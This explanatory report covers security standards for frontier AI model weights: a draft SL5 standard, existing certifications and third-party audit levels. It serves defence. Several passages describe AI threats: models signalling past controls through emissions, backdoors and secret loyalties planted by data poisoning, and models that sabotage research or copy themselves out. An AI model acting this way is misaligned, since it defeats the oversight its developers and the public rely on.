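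A test with one approval missing shows whether the control works, and the approval log shows whether people use it properly. If the same two employees approve hundreds of requests within seconds of each other, they are probably not reading them. SL3 already includes approval by several people, so a developer at that level has less to change here than elsewhere. But the draft lets each developer decide which operations need two people, and a short list could omit an important one, such as restoring a backup copy of the weights.

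### Staff vetting in five tiers

Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to covered models and critical infrastructure. Staff at the lowest two levels sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept basic monitoring. SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs. At SenL-4, staff must also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their references. SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights, who accept limits on what they may do after leaving and intensive monitoring of their work on the most restricted systems.

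Staff at all five levels fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a secure zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Staffing one zone this way takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time staff on 40-hour weeks, not counting holiday cover.

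The tiers are meant to catch people whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, planted or pressured. They substitute for government clearances, which Thiergart considers too slow for the industry. She said in her talk that a very high share of technical staff at these companies are not US citizens, and that the companies could not replace some of them. Even private vetting would slow hiring and intrude on employees' lives, and some researchers would presumably prefer to work elsewhere.

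A more basic weakness of private vetting is that a company can check only the sources the law allows, and a state can prepare an agent with a clean record years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues describe the tiers as the closest that private vetting can feasibly come to government clearance, but they leave open whether that is enough. They mention classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal powers as alternatives. They are also unsure how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring.

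An assessor can sample vetting files, check the dates of repeat screenings, and match escort logs against door records. These checks show that the company followed its procedure, but they are weaker evidence than a cable test because a spy who passed vetting would also have a complete file. The draft partly compensates by assuming that vetting can fail and also relying on two-person approval and escorts.

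### Shielded buildings

The secure zones, called Red Zones in the draft, follow ICD 705, the US directive on facilities for handling secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. If sensitive material is in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

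Some of the requirements protect against side channels, such as radio signals and disturbances in the power supply that reveal what the machines are doing. The draft requires shielding around the zone, filtered power, and further shielding around the racks that process covered models. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, which reduces their power to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary these emissions to communicate past its controls.

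Inside a Red Zone, researchers have no phones, wireless headsets, cameras or video calls. They can discuss protected results with colleagues at other sites only through the isolated network, and they cannot take their work home. The developer has to design in the shielding from the start, before it knows for certain that the shielding will be needed.

An assessor can gather good evidence about a building's security. A technician can put a transmitter inside the shield and measure the signal outside, or set off an alarm and time the guards' response. An outside examiner could take these measurements, but the draft lets the developer's own chief security officer or site manager accredit the facility. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Self-certification fails the test for an auditable obligation, which requires an examiner able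 to reach an unwelcome verdict.

### Chips and their suppliers

AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, are normally controlled by a host computer. An attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the chips' memory. The draft requires accelerators that can block this access. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally, then encrypts the results before the host can see them. The links between chips are also encrypted. Because the weights are readable inside the chip while it is computing, the chip must resist or detect attempts to open it.

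Developers could not buy all of this when the draft appeared. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host's processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Chip makers must include new features in the design before manufacturing starts, so developers would have to negotiate them years ahead. The draft also leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

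Even with good isolation, a compromised host could carry out a composition attack, running chip operations that are each harmless and correctly signed in an order that gradually copies out the weights. One proposed remedy is firmware that accepts only an approved sequence of operations. Another is to bundle many steps and check them as a single unit. Either would make it harder for researchers to improvise, and the task force does not yet know whether these methods can handle work such as training.

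Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample of the chips. It checks that the host cannot read protected memory, that the chip rejects unsigned firmware, and that the chip can prove its identity through remote attestation. Once the chips are in use, the developer should repeat the attestation checks and record them in logs that reveal any alteration.

A hostile factory could defeat all these features by building a weakness into the chip, so the draft also requires an inventory of suppliers, security terms that bind subcontractors, screening of the people who design critical parts, and inspections by X-ray and electrical testing. The contracts, inventory and inspection reports are evidence that the developer has done the checks, but they cannot prove that every chip is clean, because testers look only at samples and a well-made implant may behave normally until someone activates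 it. The checks would delay purchases, and a developer has little freedom to reject a supplier when few companies make suitable chips.

### Protecting models from hidden tampering

Most of these controls keep the weights from getting out, but a standard also has to protect them from tampering. Thiergart argued that this would matter even if a rival country caught up with the United States. A state with an equally good model would have no reason to steal one, but it might gain a decisive lead by secretly sabotaging its competitor's research just as AI begins to automate it.

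Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might contain a backdoor that activates on a trigger. In the worst case, it would have a secret loyalty and look for ways to advance the attacker's interests without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think that today's models cannot scheme in this way, but that later ones may be able to.

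An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a model without breaking into the developer's systems, by publishing malicious documents that end up in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 such documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At an average of 1,150 tokens each, that is about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of the malicious documents, the attacker has to publish a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. If 250 documents would also be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than those tested, which nobody has shown, even an excellent filter would offer little protection.

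The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, with human reviewers checking at least a sample of what the system flags. Developers must also record which version of the detector examined which data, so they can rescreen it when detectors improve. Because of the screening, researchers will wait longer for data and lose some good material to false alarms. The task force concedes that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and considers this an open research problem. Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack that got past an AI reviewer even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

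### Requirements that would protect integrity

The draft's detailed integrity rules cover code, chip firmware and incoming data. For the weights, Banerjee and Aarne propose checking the model in use against a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Together with signed copies saved during training, this would reveal an attacker who swapped the approved model for a poisoned one, but not poison already in the approved model. It also doesn't work well during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to check against.

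For that period, a developer needs a record of how it built the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing training data where nobody can overwrite it, logging every filter and change, and recording where each item came from. If another model generated the data, the record should name that model, because it may have been compromised too. In principle, the developer would also save the model at every training step. For a file of 10¹² bytes and 100,000 steps, that comes to 100 million gigabytes for the weights alone, so a workable standard would have to require fewer snapshots.

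At least two people should approve any change to the training data and the release of each model. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need, which would let them make a model secretly loyal to them. The requirement should therefore also apply to the chief executive, with no emergency exception that one person can invoke.

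Secrecy and integrity sometimes conflict. If a developer keeps its data filters secret and divides the work among separate teams, an attacker will find it harder to design poisoned data that gets through. But the few employees who understand the whole process will then have more power to misuse it. To check such a system, an assessor can insert known malicious samples and see whether the filters stop them, choose a released model and trace its recorded history, or attempt an unauthorised swap. Good results show that the system resists known methods of attack, but they cannot establish that a model is free of backdoors.

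AI models could also be the attackers. The draft treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a new kind of insider. Some defences against state attackers, including the bandwidth cap and the ban on unsigned code, would also hinder such a model, but version 0.1 has none designed specifically for this threat.

### Values the draft leaves open

Two competent assessors applying the same standard should reach the same verdict, but the draft is not yet specific enough to ensure this. It leaves the developer to decide which models to cover, how often to test for leaks and how low to set the bandwidth cap. The task force has also not settled whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

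Suppose two developers each hold a model of 10¹² bytes and claim to follow the draft. One sets its cap at 32 kB per second and the other at 1 MB per second. Copying the weights would take about a year at the first company and less than 12 days at the second, yet both could say they had a cap based on their own view of the threat.

Setting the same cap for everyone would not work either, because models differ in size and soon grow. It would be better to require that copying the smallest useful version of the weights take at least a year, even through every enclave at once, and that an outside tester measure this every quarter. Each developer could then work out its own cap, and would have to recalculate it whenever it compressed the model or opened another enclave.

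## What existing security standards and certificates cover

No assessor can yet certify a developer against the SL5 draft because it leaves too many values unspecified. Developers that want to reassure customers rely instead on general security standards, which were written for ordinary software companies and government contractors. These standards cover much of what protects model weights, such as logins, software updates and staff access. But they often let a company choose what the assessor looks at, and hardly any specify an attacker to defend against.

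Only some existing security standards lead to a certificate. SOC 2 is a report in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion of a company's controls. ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 are international standards against which companies can be certified. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes frameworks and lists of controls but does not certify companies. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, turns NIST's controls into requirements, and an independent assessor tests whether a service meets them.

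| Standard | What it covers | Who assesses | Against which attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over a service's security and, if the company chooses, its availability, confidentiality, processing and privacy | An independent accountancy firm | None named |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's system for managing information security | A certification body, with yearly follow-up visits | Whichever the company identifies in its own risk assessment |
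| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI responsibly, including effects on people | A certification body, with yearly follow-up visits | None named; security is a small part |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Broad goals for preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks | The company itself or a consultant | Whichever the company has in mind |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, with baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems | For federal systems, the agency's assessors | None named; the baseline depends on the harm a breach would do |
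| NIST SP 800-171 | Secrecy of sensitive but unclassified government information held by contractors | The contractor or, for many defence contracts, an accredited assessor | None named |
| NIST SP 800-172 | Extra protection for the most important of that information | Government assessors, for selected defence contracts | Skilled, well-funded attackers who persist for a long time |
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services for federal data whose loss could be catastrophic | An accredited assessor, after which the government decides | None named |

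RAND bases its security levels on the attacker. US agencies instead choose a FedRAMP baseline by the potential impact of a breach on confidentiality, integrity and availability, according to Schellman's *FedRAMP Baselines Explained* (2026). A police database and a frontier model might both count as high-impact, but a foreign intelligence service would probably spend far more to get the model.

FedRAMP's *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology* scored each control in the High baseline on how well it blocks, detects or responds to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. An assessor can use these scores to see which controls matter most against a given technique. But the scores don't show whether a control would work against an OC5 operation, which may use methods that no public catalogue lists.

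One clear advantage of FedRAMP over a promise to "follow SP 800-53" is that every cloud company at the same baseline has to meet the same requirements. Many of NIST's controls contain blanks, such as how often to repeat a check, which each organisation fills in for itself. FedRAMP takes NIST's controls, sets values of its own and adds further requirements.

The consultancy Elevate Consult reports in *FedRAMP Controls* that new rules replace FedRAMP's Low, Moderate and High labels with Classes A to D. The classes describe how much assurance a company provides rather than how much harm a breach would do. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027.

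### Which developers hold which certificates

By the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both listed a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate on their public security pages. Anthropic had also announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. Google's cloud division, which sells access to Google's models, listed all three along with FedRAMP High.

US agencies can also use some Anthropic and OpenAI models through government cloud services with FedRAMP High approval, which are run by larger companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. That approval covers the cloud company's service, but not the developer's offices or the cluster where the developer trained the model.

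NIST does not certify organizations against the Cybersecurity Framework or SP 800-53, so a developer that calls itself "aligned" with either is usually giving its own opinion. A SOC 2 claim is backed by an independent auditor's report, but companies normally show the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public usually can't see any exceptions the auditor found.

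### How to read a certificate

The system boundary determines which machines, buildings, staff and software the assessor examines. An ISO 27001 certificate has a scope statement of a sentence or two, and a SOC 2 report has a longer description of the system. *FedRAMP requirements*, a guide from the compliance software firm Vanta, includes a defined and documented boundary in its checklist for even FedRAMP's lowest baseline. A company can draw its boundary around one product. It can also leave out a supplier's controls, such as those of the owner of a rented data centre, and the reader then needs the supplier's report too.

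The company still has a lot of choice over the controls inside the boundary. SOC 2 sets general criteria, such as restricting access to authorised people, and the company writes controls that it believes meet them. ISO 27001 comes with a reference list of 93 controls, and the company may exclude any of them if it can justify doing so. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, which is more informative than the certificate.

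Security reports and certificates also cover different periods. A SOC 2 Type 1 report describes the design of the controls on a single day. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. An ISO certificate lasts three years, but the auditors who return each year check only a sample of the system.

In a SOC 2 report, an exception is a case where the auditor found that a control had not worked as described. An auditor can list several exceptions and still give a favourable overall opinion. Exceptions appear deep in the report, next to the individual tests, so a reader who stops at the opinion letter will miss them.

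### A valid report that leaves out the training cluster

Suppose a developer called Larkfield AI sells a chatbot and an API. It has a SOC 2 Type 2 report for April 2025 to March 2026, with a favourable opinion and one exception. The system description covers "the Larkfield chatbot, the Larkfield API and their supporting databases". Larkfield trains its models in a rented data centre on a separate network, which the description doesn't mention.

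The service that customers use runs in two regions, each with a copy of the finished weights. The training cluster holds another copy, plus 49 intermediate versions saved during training. The auditor examined only the systems that run the customer service, which hold two of the 52 sets of weights worth stealing. The other 50 are on the training cluster, where about 400 researchers can read them.

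Larkfield also chose modest controls for the two copies inside the boundary. Administrators log in with a second factor, and managers review access rights every quarter. Larkfield does not cap outgoing data or require two people to approve copying the weights, so the auditor had neither control to test, and one administrator could copy the weights even if every control in the report worked.

The exception concerns former employees. The auditor sampled 25 of the 300 people who left that year and found two whose accounts still worked a week later. If the same rate holds for all 300, about 24 accounts stayed open too long. Because the sample is small, the real number could be a handful or more than 70.

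A customer reads the report in November 2026, more than seven months after the period it covers ended. Larkfield opened a third region in July, and no auditor has examined it. Companies often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but their own managers write the letter.

Everything in this report is true, and it offers some reassurance to customers who care about the privacy of their chat records. Anyone who wants to know whether Larkfield's weights are safe should ask for a list of every place they exist, including backups and intermediate versions, and compare it with the boundary.

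### How the standards compare with RAND's levels

As a rough guide, SP 800-171 sits near SL3 and the high-impact baselines sit near SL4. Both placements are generous to the general standards.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a developer could adopt them step by step within six to 12 months. These controls can now be compared directly with SP 800-171, whose widely used second revision has 110 requirements. One requirement can bundle several controls, so the counts alone are weak evidence of a gap, but the content also differs. RAND expects several people to approve sensitive access at SL3, whereas NIST introduces two-person approval only in SP 800-172. SP 800-171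 also focuses on keeping information secret, so it does little to stop someone tampering with a model.

The upper limit of what existing standards cover is harder to determine. An unsigned online *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud systems that hold secret information. Impact Level 6 contains FedRAMP High and three other sets of requirements. The catalogue changes some of the selections and adds new controls, so FedRAMP High is well short of SL5. It doesn't fully reach SL4 either, because RAND's list for that level includes a hardware limit on outgoing data and four independent layers of security.

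A developer would have a strong start on SL4 if it met FedRAMP High across its training systems, rather than only for a chatbot sold to government agencies.

### What the general standards omit

Most of the gaps concern things ordinary companies don't have. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists among them the protection of weights, the integrity of training data, and distillation attacks, in which someone trains an imitation on a model's answers. It also lists problems with AI agents, such as how far an agent may act on its own and how agents communicate with one another.

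Some of the missing protections are in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue but not in its baselines. For example, the catalogue has a control for preventing exfiltration, but NIST leaves it out of even the high-impact baseline, so an organisation has to choose to add it. A company could meet that baseline without working out how long its weights would take to copy.

The general standards don't cover protecting data on a chip from the chip's own host computer, or stopping a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. Their requirements for classifying and restricting documents don't work well for algorithmic insights, which spread through conversation.

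### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is trying to fill some of these gaps with its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The overlays adapt SP 800-53, as the SL5 draft does, and NIST stresses that they are voluntary.

In January, NIST (2026) published an outline for a five-volume series. The first volume explains the method, and three others are for organisations that use predictive AI, generative AI or AI agents. NIST plans to release the volume for AI developers, 8605C, fourth. It intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

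In January, only the volume on predictive AI had detailed content. Its two examples are a company that predicts when machines will need repair and one that screens job applicants. Neither is much like a frontier developer protecting model weights worth billions of dollars.

The outline also shows that an overlay can leave much unspecified. In its sample of 11 controls, NIST planned to recommend a value for only one, vulnerability scanning. It planned to add explanatory guidance for the other ten, including the control for preventing exfiltration. NIST called the sample illustrative, so the finished volumes may be stricter.

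More important for developers, NIST assumes that the AI system is of moderate impact and that the organisation already meets the moderate baseline. In US government terms, moderate impact means that a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. That level may suit a firm that screens job applicants, but it is too low for a model whose theft could threaten national security. An overlay built on it would leave out controls that even an ordinary high-impact system needs. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and said it would revisit it.

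### The Frontier Model Forum's practices

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Its guidance on basic security, the *Issue Brief*, draws on what its members have published and on discussions with their security staff, so it fairly reflects what these companies can agree on.

Most of the advice is sound. Members should give staff only the access they need, require two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks, encrypt weights, watch for insider threats and pay outsiders who report flaws. A few items are precise enough to test, such as using version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that encrypts data in transit. Others depend on terms that each company can define for itself, such as "security-critical" tasks.

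The Forum also recommends that members use SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and hire independent auditors even when no rule requires it. Its example of such an audit is SOC 3, a short public version of SOC 2 that leaves out the individual tests and their results. A developer could follow this advice by publishing a SOC 3 report, but outsiders would not see any exceptions the auditor found.

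The brief calls itself a starting point and says its recommendations may not apply to all firms in all situations. Because of that qualification, no company can be shown to have violated it, so it is shared advice rather than a standard.

### The UK AI Security Institute's programme

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. On 12 October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices and controls the institute considers most urgent.

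AISI argues that recent progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, likewise describes AISI's document as guidance on gaps that arise during training and evaluation. So far AISI has only a list of priorities. It hopes to develop best practice with industry, which could later inform formal technical standards.

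AISI also states that it does not seek to mandate requirements. It has little choice. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company even to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. A voluntary approach may make developers more willing to explain how their systems work. But it also lets them reject expensive practices, and the controls that stop state attackers tend to be expensive.

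### Other attempts

ETSI, a European technical standards body, has gone further on one part of the problem by publishing requirements for the computing platforms that host AI. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) summarises them. The specification prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine. It also calls for isolation between users who share a chip, and for verifiable records of how a model was trained. Its six groups of requirements run from access control to resilience, but none covers vetting staff or guarding buildings, so a platform could meet them all even if a spy could easily get a job at the company.

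In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These practices should help a developer respond to such an incident, but they don't set a level of protection for model weights.

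Researchers outside government have also produced lists of controls. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* matches NIST controls to a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's broader guidance on AI risk for developers of large models and includes material on protecting weights. With so many lists available, a developer can choose the one that suits it.

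### Why agreement has been slow

Standards bodies work more slowly than chip makers. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. By January 2026 it was aiming for April to June, with final versions a year or more later. NVIDIA has been announcing new chips about once a year, so a control that names a particular chip feature could be out of date before the final version is published. Updates also have to happen in sequence, because each document builds on another. When NIST made minor changes to SP 800-53 in August 2025, FedRAMP had to revise its baselines to match. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for AI-specific data-centre standards that are easy to update.

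Secrecy makes it hard to agree on the threat. Public cases understate the threat, so Gekker and colleagues want standards bodies to use intelligence from governments and large companies. Much of that intelligence is classified, so the people who write a requirement may be unable to explain the reason for it, and a developer that thinks it excessive cannot check whether it is. Developers are just as guarded about their defences. Barrett and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details such as vulnerabilities out of public documents but sharing them with auditors. That helps auditors judge one company, but it is less help to a committee that must compare several companies before writing a common rule.

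Few people know both frontier AI and how to defend against state attackers. *AI Security Priorities* has 12 authors, four of whom had already worked on RAND's reports on model weights or algorithmic insights. Governments need the same people and pay less than companies do, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical staff anyway. A small group can agree quickly, but its members may also miss the same problems, and few outsiders are qualified to point them out.

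Many of these experts also have something to sell. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to frontier developers, and two of them own part of the company. The paper discloses that new standards could expand Irregular's market and that its staff helped design the research. RAND gave the independent reviewers this disclosure and asked them to look for bias. The recommendations may still be right, and a wider group of experts produced the ranking, but a government that adopted the recommendations would want advice from people with no stake in the result.

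A vendor can also publish its own standard. OPAQUE, which sells secure computing, released one that keeps weights encrypted until a customer's hardware proves that it meets agreed conditions. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the public test suite has 91 checks, all of which use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of graphics chips. OPAQUE separately ran the exchange on real hardware. Passing all 91 checks shows that the software logic works, but not whether the machine that will hold the weights is secure.

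### What a common standard still needs

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked AI security standards seventh for cost-effectiveness but did not place them among the ten most important priorities. Standards therefore look like a fairly cheap improvement, but not the most important one. The ranking is based on the views of about 20 people, so small differences in position mean little.

The paper's research agenda begins with a matrix. Its rows would be the parts of an AI system, such as hardware, networks, data and models, and its columns would be security aims, such as isolation, supervision and redundancy. Experts would then decide which controls each combination needs. For example, duplicate hardware might make sense only for critical infrastructure, while isolating software containers from one another should apply everywhere. People writing a standard could look for empty cells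 to find what they had missed.

Another project would write a standard for securing training runs without slowing them much. The machines would have to prove their identity and permissions continuously, and the standard would state how much delay is acceptable at each stage. Researchers would also have to turn SL3 to SL5 into concrete requirements, with rules for when each level applies and how a company can verify its compliance. RAND's 262 controls and the SL5 draft are early attempts at this, so SL4 has the least detailed guidance. A further project would cover the text a model holds in memory during a conversation, where an attacker can hide instructions or extract data over many turns.

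Gekker and colleagues also want requirements with measurable properties, such as how quickly monitoring must detect an intruder and how many false alarms it may raise. Lists of security controls written specifically for AI often lack these. For example, one of RAND's controls for model weights reads: "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." This sets no limit on how many people a company may authorise, so it can comply whether it authorises 30 or 3,000.

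## How a third-party security audit works

Suppose Larkfield AI, the imaginary developer whose SOC 2 report left out its training cluster, has since removed its 400 researchers' access to the weights and now tells customers, "Our model weights are accessible to fewer than 50 people." An auditor can check this claim because it gives a number, which a rule like "authorized personnel only" does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an audit could run, from agreeing on the scope to monitoring the company after the report.

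### Fixing the claim

Most of the terms in Larkfield's sentence need definitions. "Accessible" could mean that someone can copy the file or only that they can send the model questions. "People" might exclude contractors, data centre technicians, and engineers who share an automated account. "Fewer than 50" might be the count from a day when unusually few people had access.

Before anyone looks at evidence, the auditor and Larkfield agree on a longer version of the claim: on every day from July to December, at most 49 people, whoever employs them, could read or copy any model's weights. The count includes anyone who could do so through a shared account or through physical access to the machines. It also includes people who need a colleague's approval, because two of them could collude.

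Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's. They also suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and pass mark before they see any results, so nobody can change the pass mark later. But they acknowledge that frontier AI has no accepted, detailed set of audit criteria, so for now auditors have to write many of their own.

### Drawing the boundary

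Larkfield now has 53 sets of weights, since opening its third region, and an audit limited to the customer service would cover only three of them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it covered but misleading about the company as a whole. One of their examples is a developer with a well-defended API and much weaker protection for its stored weights.

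The auditor therefore needs an inventory of every set of weights, and should not rely on Larkfield's alone. Storage records show which disks hold files of the right size, backup schedules show where copies go, and invoices show which data centres Larkfield rents. Finding a 54th set in these records would be serious in itself, because it would mean Larkfield has lost track of its own weights.

### Agreeing access

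The contract sets out what the auditor may examine, how it may store the information, and when Larkfield may restrict or end access. It should also name an independent mediator, because a company could otherwise block an awkward request by arguing about it until the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

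To check this claim, the auditor needs permission settings, records of who holds the decryption keys, logs, staff lists and door records, but not access to the weights. Larkfield can share this evidence with less commercial risk than its training methods, although the evidence would be useful to a thief.

### Gathering evidence

The auditor starts with Larkfield's own list and then looks for people it omits.

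| Evidence | What the auditor finds | People with access so far |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | An access list of 41 employees | 41 |
| Configurations | Five administrators who can grant themselves access | 46 |
| Interviews and logs | Seven engineers who restore backups through a shared account | 53 |
| Site visit | Six data centre technicians who can remove unencrypted disks | 59 |

The claim is false, although nobody at Larkfield lied. The security team counted the people it had approved, while the auditor counted everyone who could get in. An engineer on the night shift mentioned the shared account in an interview, and the logs then showed who had used it. The auditor would probably have missed the account by reading only the policies.

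### Sampling

The auditor can count every permission with a short program. But someone has to read the written reason for each use of the weights, and Larkfield approved 2,400 requests to use the weights in six months, so the auditor reads 60 chosen at random. If 5% of all the approvals were improper, the chance of missing every one would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Finding no improper approvals in the sample is therefore good evidence against widespread carelessness, but poor evidence against a single theft, because one bad approval among 2,400 has only a 2.5% chance of being in the sample.

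If more than 49 people had access for ten days during a busy launch, an auditor who checked 12 random days would miss it about half the time. The auditor can instead use the log of permission changes to reconstruct the count for every day, provided that Larkfield kept the log and nobody could edit it.

### Reporting and following up

Larkfield sees a draft and may correct factual errors, and the auditor records any objections. Brundage and colleagues want the final report to state its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Larkfield's auditor reports that 59 people had access and recommends closing the shared account and encrypting the disks, which would reduce the number to 46.

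The board and senior executives receive the full report, and the public gets a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The summary can leave out names and the details of the shared account, but it should give the original count even if Larkfield has already fixed the faults. Otherwise customers would learn that 46 people have access without learning that the company's earlier claim was wrong.

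The auditor then returns to confirm that the shared account no longer works and that the technicians can't read the disks. The auditor's conclusion should lapse when something important changes, such as Larkfield opening a fourth region. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, and automatic monitoring for settings that change daily.

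Someone who has only the report can often tell which steps a weak audit skipped.

| Stage | What a weak audit skips | How this shows in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and criteria | Defining "accessible" and "people" | It repeats the company's sentence and tests it against the company's own policy |
| Boundary | An independent inventory of weights | The scope names a product and gives no reasons for exclusions |
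| Access | The right to see raw settings and choose interviewees | It relies on "information provided by management" and lists no refused requests |
| Evidence | Comparing documents with settings, logs and buildings | The auditor "reviewed" and "discussed" controls but describes no tests |
| Sampling | Random selection by the auditor | It omits the sample size, the total or who chose the sample |
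| Findings | Failures and disagreements | It offers general approval without numbers or a level of assurance |
| Public summary | The auditor's check that the summary is fair | Only the company has signed it |
| Follow-up | Retesting | It says that management "has addressed" the problem, and has no expiry date |

### Four levels of assurance

An audit that finds no problems in three weeks deserves less trust than one that finds none in two years of unrestricted access. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

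| Level | Time and cost | What it examines, and with what access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One AI system, through an API, with some internal documents and company statements | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden |
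| AAL-2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems and wider company practice, with a partial view of model internals, sample logs, decision records and interviews across teams | Negligence, cherry-picked results and departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3: high | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Corrupted monitoring tools; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware |
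| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The whole company, with tamper-evident records, several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could be, for example, every company that had a model within three months of the best available at some point in the past year. Brundage and colleagues do not say who should eventually need AAL-3 or AAL-4, but they want companies to start pilots.

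According to the paper, auditors could already reach AAL-1 in January 2026 and could be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so these authors have a stake in demand for audits. But the proposal would also constrain those organisations, since auditors at AAL-3 could no longer take payment from the companies they audit.

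### Larkfield's claim at each level

At AAL-1, the auditor examines only the chatbot. The auditor receives the list of 41 employees and a signed statement, interviews the head of security, and reports finding nothing to contradict the claim for that system. The report is accurate, but a customer learns little more from it than from Larkfield's own website.

An AAL-2 auditor checks the list against settings and logs, and interviews staff in several teams. It could find all 59 people if its sample included the backups and the data centre. Larkfield fixes the faults, and the count falls to 46. But last year a research team copied one model to an old storage account, and 30 other people can still read that copy. The auditor didn't sample that account, so it wrongly confirms that the claim is now true.

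An AAL-3 auditor is allowed to look anywhere and monitors storage continuously, so it would probably find the forgotten copy and raise the count to 76. Someone at Larkfield could still fool the auditor by feeding edited logs to the monitoring system. AAL-4 is meant to catch this too, through hardware-signed records, separate audit teams, surprise visits and rewards for employees who report hidden copies.

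Even at AAL-4, it is very hard to rule out a small act such as someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, an example given by Brundage and colleagues. Larkfield's claim also covers only how many people have access, not whether an intruder could gain it. Checking that requires a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in.

AAL-2 is probably enough for a business customer, whose main worry is carelessness. A government that fears a foreign intelligence service would want at least AAL-3, which no auditor has yet shown it can deliver.

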